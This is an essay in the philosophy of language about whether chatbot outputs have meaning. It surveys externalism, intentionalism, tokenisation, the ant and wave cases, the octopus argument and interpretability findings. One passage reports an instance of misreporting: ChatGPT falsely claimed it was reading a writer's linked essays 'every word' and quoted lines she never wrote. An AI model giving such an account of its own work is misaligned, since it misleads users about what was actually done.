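# Whether the outputs of language models have determinate content

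## What it takes for a string to say something

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, following statistical patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most people read their output as ordinary English, but philosophers disagree about whether it says anything. Some hold that a chatbot's sentence means what the same sentence would mean in a newspaper, while others hold that it means nothing because nobody meant anything by it.

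Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and the output is "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take this case from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever and ask whether the output expresses a truth. It does only if Madrid is the capital of Spain and the words have the right meanings. "Madrid" has to refer to the Spanish city, not the town in Iowa, and "capital" has to mean a seat of government, not a sum of money. Nobody doubts that Madrid is the capital, so the dispute is over whether the words in the output have these meanings.

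The content of a sentence on a given occasion is the proposition it expresses, which is true or false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the sentence is true. The set for the Madrid sentence includes the actual world and excludes any world in which Spain moved its government to Seville. A sentence has determinate content if there is a fact about which proposition it expresses, at least within narrow limits. The limits allow for ordinary vagueness. The Madrid sentence is true even though nobody can say to the metre where Madrid ends.

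### Four questions about one output

Anyone who wants to judge a language model's output true or false has to distinguish four questions: whether it is an English sentence, what the sentence means, what its producer meant, and whether anyone asserted anything.

Marks need more than the right shape to be English. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recalls an ant that happens to trace the letters "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls across a beach. The ant has not used that sentence. An inscription is a particular written or displayed occurrence of a string. The ant's trail and a line in a history book may be inscriptions of the same string, but only the line in the book is plainly a sentence.

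If the output is a sentence, it has a standing meaning, which is the meaning its words have by convention in the language, independent of context. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. A sentence's content can change while its standing meaning stays the same. The standing meaning of "She is happy" requires a single female who is neither speaker nor listener, but doesn't determine which one. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone producing the sentence while pointing at a cat called Betty, then while talking about a friend called Annie, then while watching Annie's daughter open her birthday presents.

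Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to convey, and it can differ from what the words mean. A person who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say by mistake "Rats belong to the family felidae". Stone and Stojnić judge that this person has said something false and would lose the point in a trivia contest, even though the intended thought was true. On their view, then, one can ask what Claude's output means without first deciding whether Claude meant anything by it.

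To assert something is to put it forward as true, so an assertion must have content. But a sentence can have content without anyone asserting it. In "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassy will be there", the opening clause is true or false, but the speaker does not assert it. An actor's lines also have content that the actor does not assert. So showing that chatbot output has content would not settle whether the chatbot asserted anything, while showing that it has none would rule assertion out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if the outputs assert nothing, people who learn from them are not learning from testimony.

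Whether a language model's output has content matters even to people who care little about whether it counts as an assertion. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had linked to. ChatGPT replied, in part, "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that calling the reply false grants it content, because a string that expresses nothing cannot be false. A sceptic could say instead that the string leads readers to believe something false. Stone and Stojnić allow that such restatements are possible, but find them cumbersome and evasive.

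### What could settle the meaning

A semantic theory states what the expressions of a language mean, for example, that "Madrid" refers to Madrid. A metasemantic theory explains what makes that so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* describes the metasemantic task as finding what it is about a person or group that gives their symbols the meanings they have. An earlier version of the entry draws an analogy with an anthropologist studying table manners, who might record which acts count as rude in a certain group, or might ask how an act comes to be rude in any group. The argument about chatbots is metasemantic, because all parties agree on what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means in English but disagree about what it takes for a given inscription to have that meaning.

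Content is underdetermined when standing meaning alone does not settle it, though something else may, and indeterminate when nothing settles it, so that there is no fact of the matter. For example, Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, which is tall for a boy of five but short for a human being. The standing meaning of "tall" in "Malik is quite tall" does not settle which comparison applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that when a babysitter utters the sentence, her intention settles the comparison, so the content is only underdetermined. When a model produces the sentence, and the user's prompt has not already supplied a comparison, they hold that nothing settles it and the content is indeterminate. Stone and Stojnić agree that standing meaning leaves a gap, but reply that rules of the language itself fix how such expressions work in a stretch of discourse, for people and chatbots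 alike.

According to one answer, externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the environment and the word's history of use. The best-known argument for it is a thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1970s. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth. People there speak English, and they drink a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. But instead of H₂O, its chemical formula is a long and complicated one that Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam gave an Earth speaker of that time, Oscar, a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every belief, feeling and thought. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ. Since their psychological states are the same but their words refer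 to different things, psychological state alone does not determine what a word refers to.

The conclusion depends on the judgement that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. Putnam argued that when people point at a sample and call it water, they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what their community calls water, and that it takes science to discover which liquids are the same. A reader who thinks the word covered anything clear and drinkable in 1750 will reject that judgement.

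Putnam also gave an example from ordinary life. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of one tree was the same as his idea of the other. When he said "elm", he still referred to elms, because other members of his community could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. The example bears more directly on language models than Twin Earth does, since a model trained only on text might be in the same position with nearly every word as Putnam was with "elm". It is a further question whether a model can rely on the community as he did, through a chain of use that goes back to the things named.

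Internalists hold that an expression gets its meaning from the concept a person associates with it, and that everything relevant about the concept lies inside the mind. On one version, conceptual role semantics, "and" means what it does because people who use it are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". The account works better for logical words, which name nothing in the world, than for names like "Madrid". An internalist can respond to Twin Earth by saying that Oscar and his double mean the same thing by "water", and that the difference in their surroundings is not part of the meaning.

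Neither doctrine alone settles whether a chatbot's outputs have meaning. Grindrod observes that externalism gives outside facts some role in fixing meaning, but that we still can't ignore how a model works. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist premise about reference but still conclude that the outputs are meaningless. They follow the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the people they learned it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can have this deferential intention.

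### How a model produces text

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into model tokens, fragments that are often smaller than a word, and gives each distinct fragment a number. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). The cuts need not fall where a linguist would put them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) reports that GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

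Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec kept one fixed vector for each word, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. The transformer, the design behind current language models, recalculates the vectors in context through self-attention. For each position in the text, the model scores how strongly each other available position affects it, scales the scores to add up to one, and uses them to form a new vector, a weighted sum of the others. A model that generates text can use only earlier positions. Many layers repeat the operation, so "bank" ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

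One step in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment. That is true of the vector with which the word enters the model, but the later vectors, from which the model computes its output, differ when the surrounding text differs. If the model is given only "A bat is stuck in the window", the vectors are the same every time. Their main conclusion still holds after this correction, because separating two senses of a word does not amount to intending either of them.

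From the final vector the model computes a probability for every model token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A sampling procedure then picks one model token, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the most likely one. The same question can therefore get different and even contradictory answers on different occasions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count this as evidence that none of the answers expresses a settled belief.

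The numbers inside the model come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns probabilities to the next model token throughout a corpus that may contain trillions of them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later stages have other targets. In preference tuning, people judge outputs, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the reward, such as plus one for a correct solution and minus one for a wrong one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of models as trained from start to finish to predict tokens fits pretraining much better than these later stages.

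Many current systems also process images and act through other software. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, which is code that constructs prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, passes back the results and repeats until the task is complete. A chatbot may now produce the Madrid sentence after retrieving a page about Spain. This weakens any argument that starts from training on text alone, as part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's does. Stone and Stojnić doubt that these additions bring such systems closer to having intentions. They argue that the additions limit what the model can output, but that the preferences encoded in the same reward model still guide the choice of words.

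### Three claims that cannot all be true

A communicative intention, in the tradition that the philosopher Paul Grice began, is an intention to affect what an audience thinks by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. With this notion Stone and Stojnić set out three claims, each with something in its favour:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Chatbot text is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
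3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Ordinary use and criticism, including complaints like Guinzburg's, support claim 1. Support for claim 2 comes from a long line of work on how speakers' intentions determine which word they used and what it refers to. For claim 3, Stone and Stojnić point to the reward model. It scores text rather than the propositions the text conveys, and it reflects the pooled preferences of paid raters rather than the current reader's state of mind.

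Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject claim 1. They hold that the strings only appear to have meaning. Readers attribute this ersatz meaning to a string by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it, much as a walker might read words in the ant's trail. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors took a similar view in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". In recent work, Cappelen and Dever reject claim 3. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. In an earlier book, they argued instead that reference doesn't require such attitudes, which amounts to rejecting claim 2.

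Stone and Stojnić, too, give up Claim 2. On their view, output is meaningful if it consists of conventional forms with the right causal history, in a discourse organised in the right way, and the same is true of human speech. Grindrod similarly argues that a model without mental states of its own can use words meaningfully by depending on an existing language. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen come close to this position. They think that membership of a linguistic community is enough for reference, and that if any intention is necessary, it is a very slight one.

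Another way to reject claim 2 depends on whose intentions count. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, because Carson intended something by the words that the machine copies. The photocopy has derived meaning, which is meaning that an item has only because of the meaning or purposes of something else. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that chatbot text has derived meaning too. If they are right, meaning may still require someone's intentions, but not the chatbot's. It is hard to say whose intentions would give the text its meaning. The people who design a bank's form letter decide what each line will tell the customer, but no designer decided that ChatGPT would use the words "those pieces" to refer to Guinzburg's essays.

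## Telling a sentence from marks that only look like one

A chatbot's output can be true or false only if it is a sentence, and looking like a sentence is not enough to make it one. To work out what else is needed, philosophers and literary critics have imagined accidents that produce the right shapes without a writer.

### The ant and the wave

The best-known example of accidental marks comes from Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. He held that if the track had instead spelled "WINSTON CHURCHILL", the letters would refer to nobody, although in almost any book they refer to Churchill. He used these cases to argue that resemblance is not sufficient for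 representation, and that it is not necessary either, because Churchill's printed name represents him without looking like him.

Putnam thought that adding an intention would not explain how the ant's line could refer to Churchill. To intend that a mark stand for Churchill, a person must already be able to think about Churchill, and a name in someone's head has no more built-in connection with the man than a line in the sand has. Putnam rejected the idea that anything, mental or physical, refers by its own nature. The ant example therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that words need intentions behind them, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a version of it to defend that view.

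The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that marks are words only if someone intended them. In their essay "Against Theory" (1982), a walker on a beach finds squiggles in the sand that spell out a stanza of Wordsworth, and can read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and, as it recedes, leaves the next stanza underneath. The walker now has to decide whether some agent made the marks, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or whether erosion and other natural processes did. If natural processes made them, Knapp and Michaels held, the marks only resemble words and are not an authorless poem. A submarine then surfaces offshore, carrying people in lab coats who cheer that their experiment has worked. Knapp and Michaels said the walker would go back to reading the marks as words, having found an author for them.

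Knapp and Michaels held that what a text means is the same thing as what its author meant, so the author's intention is more than a guide to meaning. On their view, all language is already intentional, and no intention has to be added to it. Ted Underwood points out in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* that this sets them apart from Bender and her co-authors, who treat meaning and intent as two things and ask for one to ground the other. Michaels restates the argument in a more recent essay, *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*. He writes that seeing the marks on the beach as English words already means seeing them as the work of someone who knew English and knew how to write. He adds that it would be arbitrary to let a writer's intention settle which language the marks belong to, and then to ignore it when asking what the words mean.

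In a short passage on computers in "Against Theory", Knapp and Michaels say that whether a computer can speak depends entirely on whether it can have intentions, and that the wave poem doesn't help decide this. In 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* held a forum on language models that took the essay as its starting point. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, reads Knapp and Michaels's later position as implying that ChatGPT's texts are not really texts, and that people who take them to mean something are deluded. That conclusion depends on the premise that the models have no intentions, which the 1982 essay left open.

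The wave that leaves the poem has neither an intention to write nor any connection with anyone's earlier use of English. Someone who agrees that it left no words cannot tell from this case which absence is the reason. Separating the two would require something that has no intentions but whose marks are shaped by a long history of people writing. On many accounts, a language model fits that description.

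Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, distinguish the two by the history of the words. They imagine ants at a picnic forming what looks like a sentence about the mathematician Peano, just as a text message containing the same sentence arrives from a friend, Luke. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he has said something and the ants have not, because his use of the name, unlike the ants' pattern, goes back through other people's uses to Peano. They think chatbots look closer to Luke than to the ants, though they don't regard the matter as settled.

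### What makes an inscription a case of a particular word

Shape does not even determine which word an inscription is. People can misspell or mispronounce a word and still produce it, and different words can sound the same, such as "capital", the city where a government sits, and "Capitol", the building where a legislature meets.

The philosopher David Kaplan proposed in 1990 that a speaker's intention determines which word they utter. If an examiner says a word and asks someone to repeat it, and that person sincerely intends to do so, then on Kaplan's view they have uttered that word, however badly they pronounce it. To form that intention, they must have picked up the word from other people, through a chain that leads back to its origin. Someone who had never encountered English and happened to scratch "racket" on a wall would not have written an English word.

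English has two words spelled "racket". As Stone and Stojnić explain, the word for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin names of games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a loud noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. A single occurrence can't be both words, so "The racket woke the neighbours and needs new strings" is at best a joke. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", we can't tell from the letters which word the writer used. According to Kaplan, it is whichever one the writer intended.

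John Hawthorne and Ernie Lepore objected in 2011 that intention alone cannot determine which word someone has said, because there is a limit to how badly a person can garble a word and still have said it. A man who tries to say "racket" and only sneezes has surely not said it. Stone and Stojnić side with Kaplan and reply that the objection confuses which word a speaker produced with how anybody else could tell. This is a good answer for mumbling, where a hearer may have missed something, but it is less convincing for the sneeze. The dispute matters little for language models, which rarely misspell anything. If correct form is one condition on producing a word, a model meets it as well as any typist does, and so does the ant.

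In 2022 Stojnić published a different objection to Kaplan, which starts from slips of the tongue. Psychologists describe speech production as a series of automatic stages. A concept in the speaker's message activates an entry in the mental lexicon, the store of words in memory, and activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog, for example, activates "bark", "bone" and "cat" as well as "dog". Only the most active entry receives grammatical form and sound, and occasionally it is the wrong one, so a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". The speaker intended to say "racket" but didn't, so intending to say a word is not sufficient for saying it. Nor is it necessary, since the speaker said "bat" without intending to.

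Stojnić proposes that the word a person utters depends on which entry the production process selected from the lexicon, not on what the person intended. Two people have used the same word if the entries behind their utterances go back to the same coining. An utterance of "racket" is the sports word if the selected entry has its roots in Arabic, and the noise word if it began as a Middle English imitation of a sound. Speakers don't need to know any of this, but they do have to work out when they have met a new word. A child who knows only the sports word and hears a parent shout "Cut the racket!" may picture someone sawing up sports equipment before realising that this must be a different word.

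Kaplan's defenders could say that once "bat" has won, something in the speaker does aim at "bat". But this stretches "intention" to cover an automatic process that speakers neither control nor notice. It would leave little difference between the two accounts and make it harder to exclude language models merely because their processing is automatic.

### Applying the accounts to a model

If Kaplan is right, we must decide whether Claude can intend to repeat a word before we can say whether its output contains the word "Madrid". If Stojnić is right, the answer depends on how the model works and where its vocabulary came from. The vocabulary's history is easy to supply, since the model's "racket" comes from texts by people who got the word from other people, and so on back to the two coinings.

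The harder part is finding something in a model that does the job of a lexical entry. Stone and Stojnić look for it in the vectors that the model computes in context. Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only by small random amounts. But some occurrences are near words like "tennis", "serve" and "fault", and others are near "din", "awful" and "banging". The model predicts better if it treats these occurrences differently, so training gradually pushes their vectors apart. Stone and Stojnić argue that when the trained model produces text, these learned patterns influence its output much as a lexical entry influences a person's. They conclude that models, unlike waves and gusts of wind, generally do produce words.

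The comparison is a loose one. A person's lexicon has separate entries for the two words, and one of them is selected before the person makes any sound. A language model's last step is to choose among tokens, and both words are spelled with the same ones. After "The neighbours complained about the", nearly all of the probability of "racket" comes from the noise word, so it is reasonable to say that the model has produced that word. After "He noticed a weird", both words may contribute to the probability, and the model may not have selected either one. Stojnić's account may not settle which word it is until more text follows, and may not settle it even then.

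Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that identifying which item a model has selected from its pattern of activity is not straightforward. They also accept that some outputs may contain no word at all, for instance when a prompt includes a "glitch token", a token that can trigger erratic behaviour. Stone and Stojnić compare such failures to human speech errors and do not think they give reason to doubt the ordinary cases.

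### The objection from tokenisation

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the problem arises earlier, when software splits the text into model tokens. Byte pair encoding chooses tokens by frequency, so a vocabulary built from English text is likely to include "ee" and "ea", which have no meaning, and to leave out "aa". They conclude that tokenization loses even the minimal information about which units are meaningful. They add that engineers use the same kind of network for images, brain scans and proteins. The network performs the same operations on numbers in each case, and nothing in the numbers indicates whether they came from words or amino acids.

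Byte pair encoding preserves word boundaries, since software can turn the sequence of numbers back into the original text, spaces included. But the model gets no labels marking where each meaningful unit begins and ends, and neither do people listening to speech. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same in casual speech, as one unbroken stream. They cite experiments that Jenny Saffran and her colleagues published in 1996, in which eight-month-old infants heard two minutes of continuous nonsense syllables and picked out the "words" from how regularly one syllable followed another. If unlabelled input ruled out having words, no child could learn to talk, so the question is whether later processing recovers the units.

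The point about proteins is correct about the network's design, which, like a speaker's neurons, is not linguistic in itself. But a network trained on English has a different history from one trained on proteins, and on Stojnić's account history is part of what makes something a word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that "bat" has the same vector whichever meaning it has, but this is true only of the vector that enters the network. For the later vectors, Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues of BERT, an early transformer from Google. The vectors for different occurrences of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters according to its sense, so an observer could often tell the sense from the vector.

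Those measurements don't carry over directly to chatbots, because BERT reads the text on both sides of a word and a chatbot's model uses only what came before. In "The bat flew out of the cave", BERT's vector for "bat" can reflect "flew" and "cave". A left-to-right model has only "The" as context when it computes its vector for "bat", so only the vectors for later words can reflect whether the bat is an animal or equipment. But such a model can be tested in other ways. Mandelkern and Linzen take the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and expect the model to give a higher probability to the names of other birds if "kiwi" means the bird than if it means the fruit. Translation is an even simpler test. French has *raquette* for the equipment and *vacarme* for the noise, so a chatbot translating "racket" into French has to choose, and current ones seldom choose wrongly when the context makes the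 sense clear. Tokenisation therefore doesn't prevent a model from telling the two words apart.

### A random typewriter

A small calculation shows how far a model is from the ant. The string "madrid is the capital of spain", in lower case, has 25 letters and 5 spaces. Suppose that a typewriter has 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space, and that a machine strikes them at random, with every key equally likely each time. The probability that the first 30 strokes produce this string is

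(1/27)³⁰ = 27⁻³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³

or about 1 in 10⁴³. If a billion of these typewriters had each typed a billion strings of that length every second since the Big Bang, there would be about 1 chance in 20 million that any of them had ever typed this one.

Now suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Spain. For simplicity, assume that each of the six words in the answer is one token, and that the model assigns each a probability of 0.9 given the question and the preceding words. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The 0.9 is invented, but no realistic figure would bring the result close to the typewriter's.

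The typewriter's sentence is an accident because its probability doesn't depend on how people use English. Its low probability doesn't make it an accident, since every other string of 30 characters is equally unlikely. That probability would be the same if nobody had ever spoken English, and so would the chance that an ant's track takes a certain shape. The model's answer is likely because many people have used these words to write about Spain. If the Spanish government had sat in Seville for centuries and people had written accordingly, training would have made "Seville" the likely answer. The same reasoning explains why a walker reads words on a beach without hesitation. Chance almost never produces words, so when they appear, somebody almost certainly wrote them.

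But not every kind of dependence on past use is enough. Suppose an engineer adjusts the typewriter so that it strikes each key as often as that letter or space occurs in English prose. The chance of the Madrid string rises to roughly 1 in 10³⁷, several hundred thousand times what it was, entirely because of how people have written English. Yet if this typewriter produced the string, the result would still seem as accidental as the ant's track. English prose has influenced how often the machine types "m" and "a", but nobody's use of the word "Madrid" explains why those six letters came out together.

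This suggests a stricter condition. For an inscription to be an instance of the word "Madrid", earlier uses of that word have to explain its form and why it appears where it does. A language model's outputs usually meet this condition, while marks left by waves never do. The condition is close to Stojnić's account, but without the requirement of a lexical entry, which was the hardest part to find in a model. Its boundary is vague. Engineers could build a series of machines that ran from letter frequencies through pairs of letters and whole words to something like ChatGPT, and there would be no obvious point at which words begin, though current chatbots are well past any plausible one.

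Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules. The comparison also works for accidents, since an ant that nudged a pawn forward two squares would not have opened a game. But people set up a chess program to play, and they agree in advance to treat its output as moves. A critic can say that this agreement makes the output count as moves, and that readers do something similar when they treat a chatbot's output as English. Knapp and Michaels would reject the stricter condition because it does not mention an author.

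Putnam raised a related doubt in the chapter that contains the ant. He imagined a machine that could converse convincingly about apples and fields but had no sense organs and no way to act on the world. He granted that it had some causal connection with apples through its programmer, who had seen them, but he thought the connection far too weak for reference. If every apple disappeared, the machine would go on talking about them just as before. This test is too strict for inscriptions, since the article on apples in a printed encyclopedia would not change either, and it would still be about apples. Putnam could reply that the article's words owe their reference to its authors, who knew what an apple was. Even if the machine itself referred to nothing, its output could still contain the English word "apple", with its whole history, so Putnam's doubt does not bear on word identity.

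## Whether meaning needs an intention behind it

Some philosophers hold that a language model's English sentences mean nothing, because nobody intends to communicate anything by them. The main source of this view is Paul Grice's 1957 paper "Meaning". Grice argued that for a speaker to mean something is for them to intend the audience to respond in a certain way, for instance by coming to believe something. The speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Grice distinguished this kind of meaning from the kind in "Those spots mean measles", where the spots are a sign of measles but nobody means anything by them.

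Grice used examples to show why he needed all of this. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to form a belief, but doesn't want him to realise that anyone wants this. The murderer has planted evidence but hasn't told the detective anything. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and didn't hide that he wanted it. But the head would have convinced her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions, so on Grice's account he showed her that John was dead but didn't tell her.

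Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words in the same way. Roughly, "It is raining" means what it does because English speakers generally use it to get others to believe that it is raining. On this account a language needs intentions somewhere in its history, but a single sentence might still get its meaning from the habits of the community. The stronger claim, that every use needs its own intention, comes more from later philosophers. Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer hold that intending to refer to something with a word is a kind of Gricean intention. Stone and Stojnić point out that if we also accept Kaplan's view of words, even which words a speaker has produced depends on communicative intentions.

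### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from meaning, which they defined as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to a communicative intent, which is something speakers can use the expression to convey. These intents usually concern the world outside language. They argued that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

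Bender and Koller told a story in which two English speakers, each alone on an island, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. This works for small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has some sticks, and that she needs help making a weapon. Bender and Koller said that the octopus would have no idea what she meant and could not help.

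As a prediction about language models, this has held up poorly. Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2, a well-known model at the time, gave useless replies to a message about a bear, but a current chatbot would give sensible advice. Training now also uses images, people's ratings and automatic checks. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), ordinary training text reflects communicative needs only indirectly, because people wrote it to meet those needs, and human feedback is a further way of fitting outputs to them. The octopus got no such feedback while learning. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone, so it no longer applies to the leading chatbots, though it may still apply to a model pretrained only on text.

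The octopus story also depends on a demanding test of understanding. Bender and Koller pointed out that the octopus could not pick out a word's referent if shown several candidates. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that competent speakers often can't do this either. Putnam, for example, could not pick out an elm. A better argument for meaninglessness would have to allow that people can talk about things they have never seen and couldn't recognise.

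### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow this, and say that their argument applies even where a speaker relies on other people for the reference of a word. It has five steps:

1. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and any set of them could have infinitely many interpretations.
2. Conventions give expressions their standing meanings, but conventions are arbitrary and vary between communities. Something must therefore connect a particular use of an expression to a particular set of conventions.
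3. The attitudes of whoever produces the expression make this connection. The producer needs some beliefs about what it means in the language, an intention or desire to express a certain proposition, and some beliefs about how others will interpret it.
4. Language models have no such attitudes.
5. Therefore their outputs have no meaning.

Their example for the third step is "There is something in the boot", where the speaker's intention determines whether "boot" has its Canadian or British meaning. They don't think a speaker can mean anything she likes. Someone in Toronto can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect her audience to understand. They also appeal to ambiguous words and pronouns, where conventions leave several readings open.

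The third step seems to require too much of ordinary speakers. A child can say that there is a dog in the garden without having the concept of a convention or any thoughts about what "dog" means in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit, so a speaker doesn't have to be able to report them. An implicit belief is a set of internal units that correspond to the things in some domain, with properties that vary systematically with the properties of those things. A speaker's beliefs about her language consist of concepts that match its expressions one to one and model what each expression contributes to the truth of a sentence. An implicit intention is a connection from such internal states to behaviour. If a person's thought that a bat is stuck in the window explains why she says so, she implicitly intends to communicate that thought.

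Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the fourth step partly on tokenisation and partly on training. They think a model learns only to predict tokens, so they conclude that any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical relations between tokens, and that its only intention could be to predict the next one. They compare how a New Yorker, Sita, and a model each respond when asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. Sita works out which places the names refer to, remembers which train runs between them and says what she remembers. On their account, the model has no memories about either place and calculates only which tokens are likely to follow.

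The definition of implicit attitudes makes the third step more plausible, because that step no longer requires sophisticated thoughts about language. But the definition also makes the fourth step harder to defend, because it doesn't require consciousness, a body or a life among other speakers. Researchers can investigate whether a system has internal states that correspond to things and explain what it says.

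### Saying what nobody intended

Slips of the tongue cast doubt on the third step. Someone thinking of cats might say that rats belong to the cat family, and so say something false. Stone and Stojnić add a case with more serious consequences. Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at 6 p.m. His watch reads 4 p.m., so he points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7 p.m.

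Stone and Stojnić think the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Dr X's words had a content he didn't intend. If meaning had to match intention closely, he would have given no instruction, and neither he nor the nurse would accept that.

An intentionalist has good grounds to reply that this case doesn't show that words can have content without an intention behind them. Dr X did not intend the nurse to medicate Jane at 7 p.m., but he did intend to speak English, to refer to whoever was in the room he was pointing at, and to count two hours from the moment he spoke. Those intentions, together with who was in the room and what time it was, determined the content that the nurse acted on. Dr X was mistaken about what that content was.

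Stone and Stojnić also imagine that Dr X sends the nurse a text message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, they say, it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to be about the patient's test. This example is weaker, because a letter about a school test doesn't become a letter about some test the neighbour is expecting when it goes to the wrong house. One could equally say that Dr X's message was always about the school test and that the nurse understandably misread it.

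The slip about rats is harder for the intentionalist, because the speaker did not intend to use the word "rats". On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, the thought that explains the utterance is about cats. If that thought determined what the speaker said, the sentence would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who already accept that conventions limit what a speaker can mean, could answer that the speaker intended to speak English and that the conventions of English determined the proposition. But then the intention determined only which language the speaker was using. The case for requiring a more specific intention would depend on ambiguous and context-sensitive expressions, where conventions may not be enough.

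A general intention to use English is also much easier to match in a machine. Training leaves a chatbot with a stable disposition to answer English questions in English and French questions in French, and this disposition plays at least part of the role that the intention plays in people. To refute the third step outright, a critic would need a clear human case with no relevant intention. Sleep talking comes close. But if a sleeper distinctly says "The train leaves at nine" and it leaves at ten, some listeners will say that the sentence was false and others that it was only noise, so neither side can use the example against the other.

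### What researchers have found inside models

The fourth step is partly a claim about what happens inside language models, and since 2025 researchers have had better methods for testing it. One method is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts something, such as the next rhyme, from a model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

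In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that mostly respond to one recognisable concept each. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of Sita than to their account of a model, because the answer depended on an internal representation of Texas and changed to match when that representation was replaced.

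The same researchers looked for signs of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The features had influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

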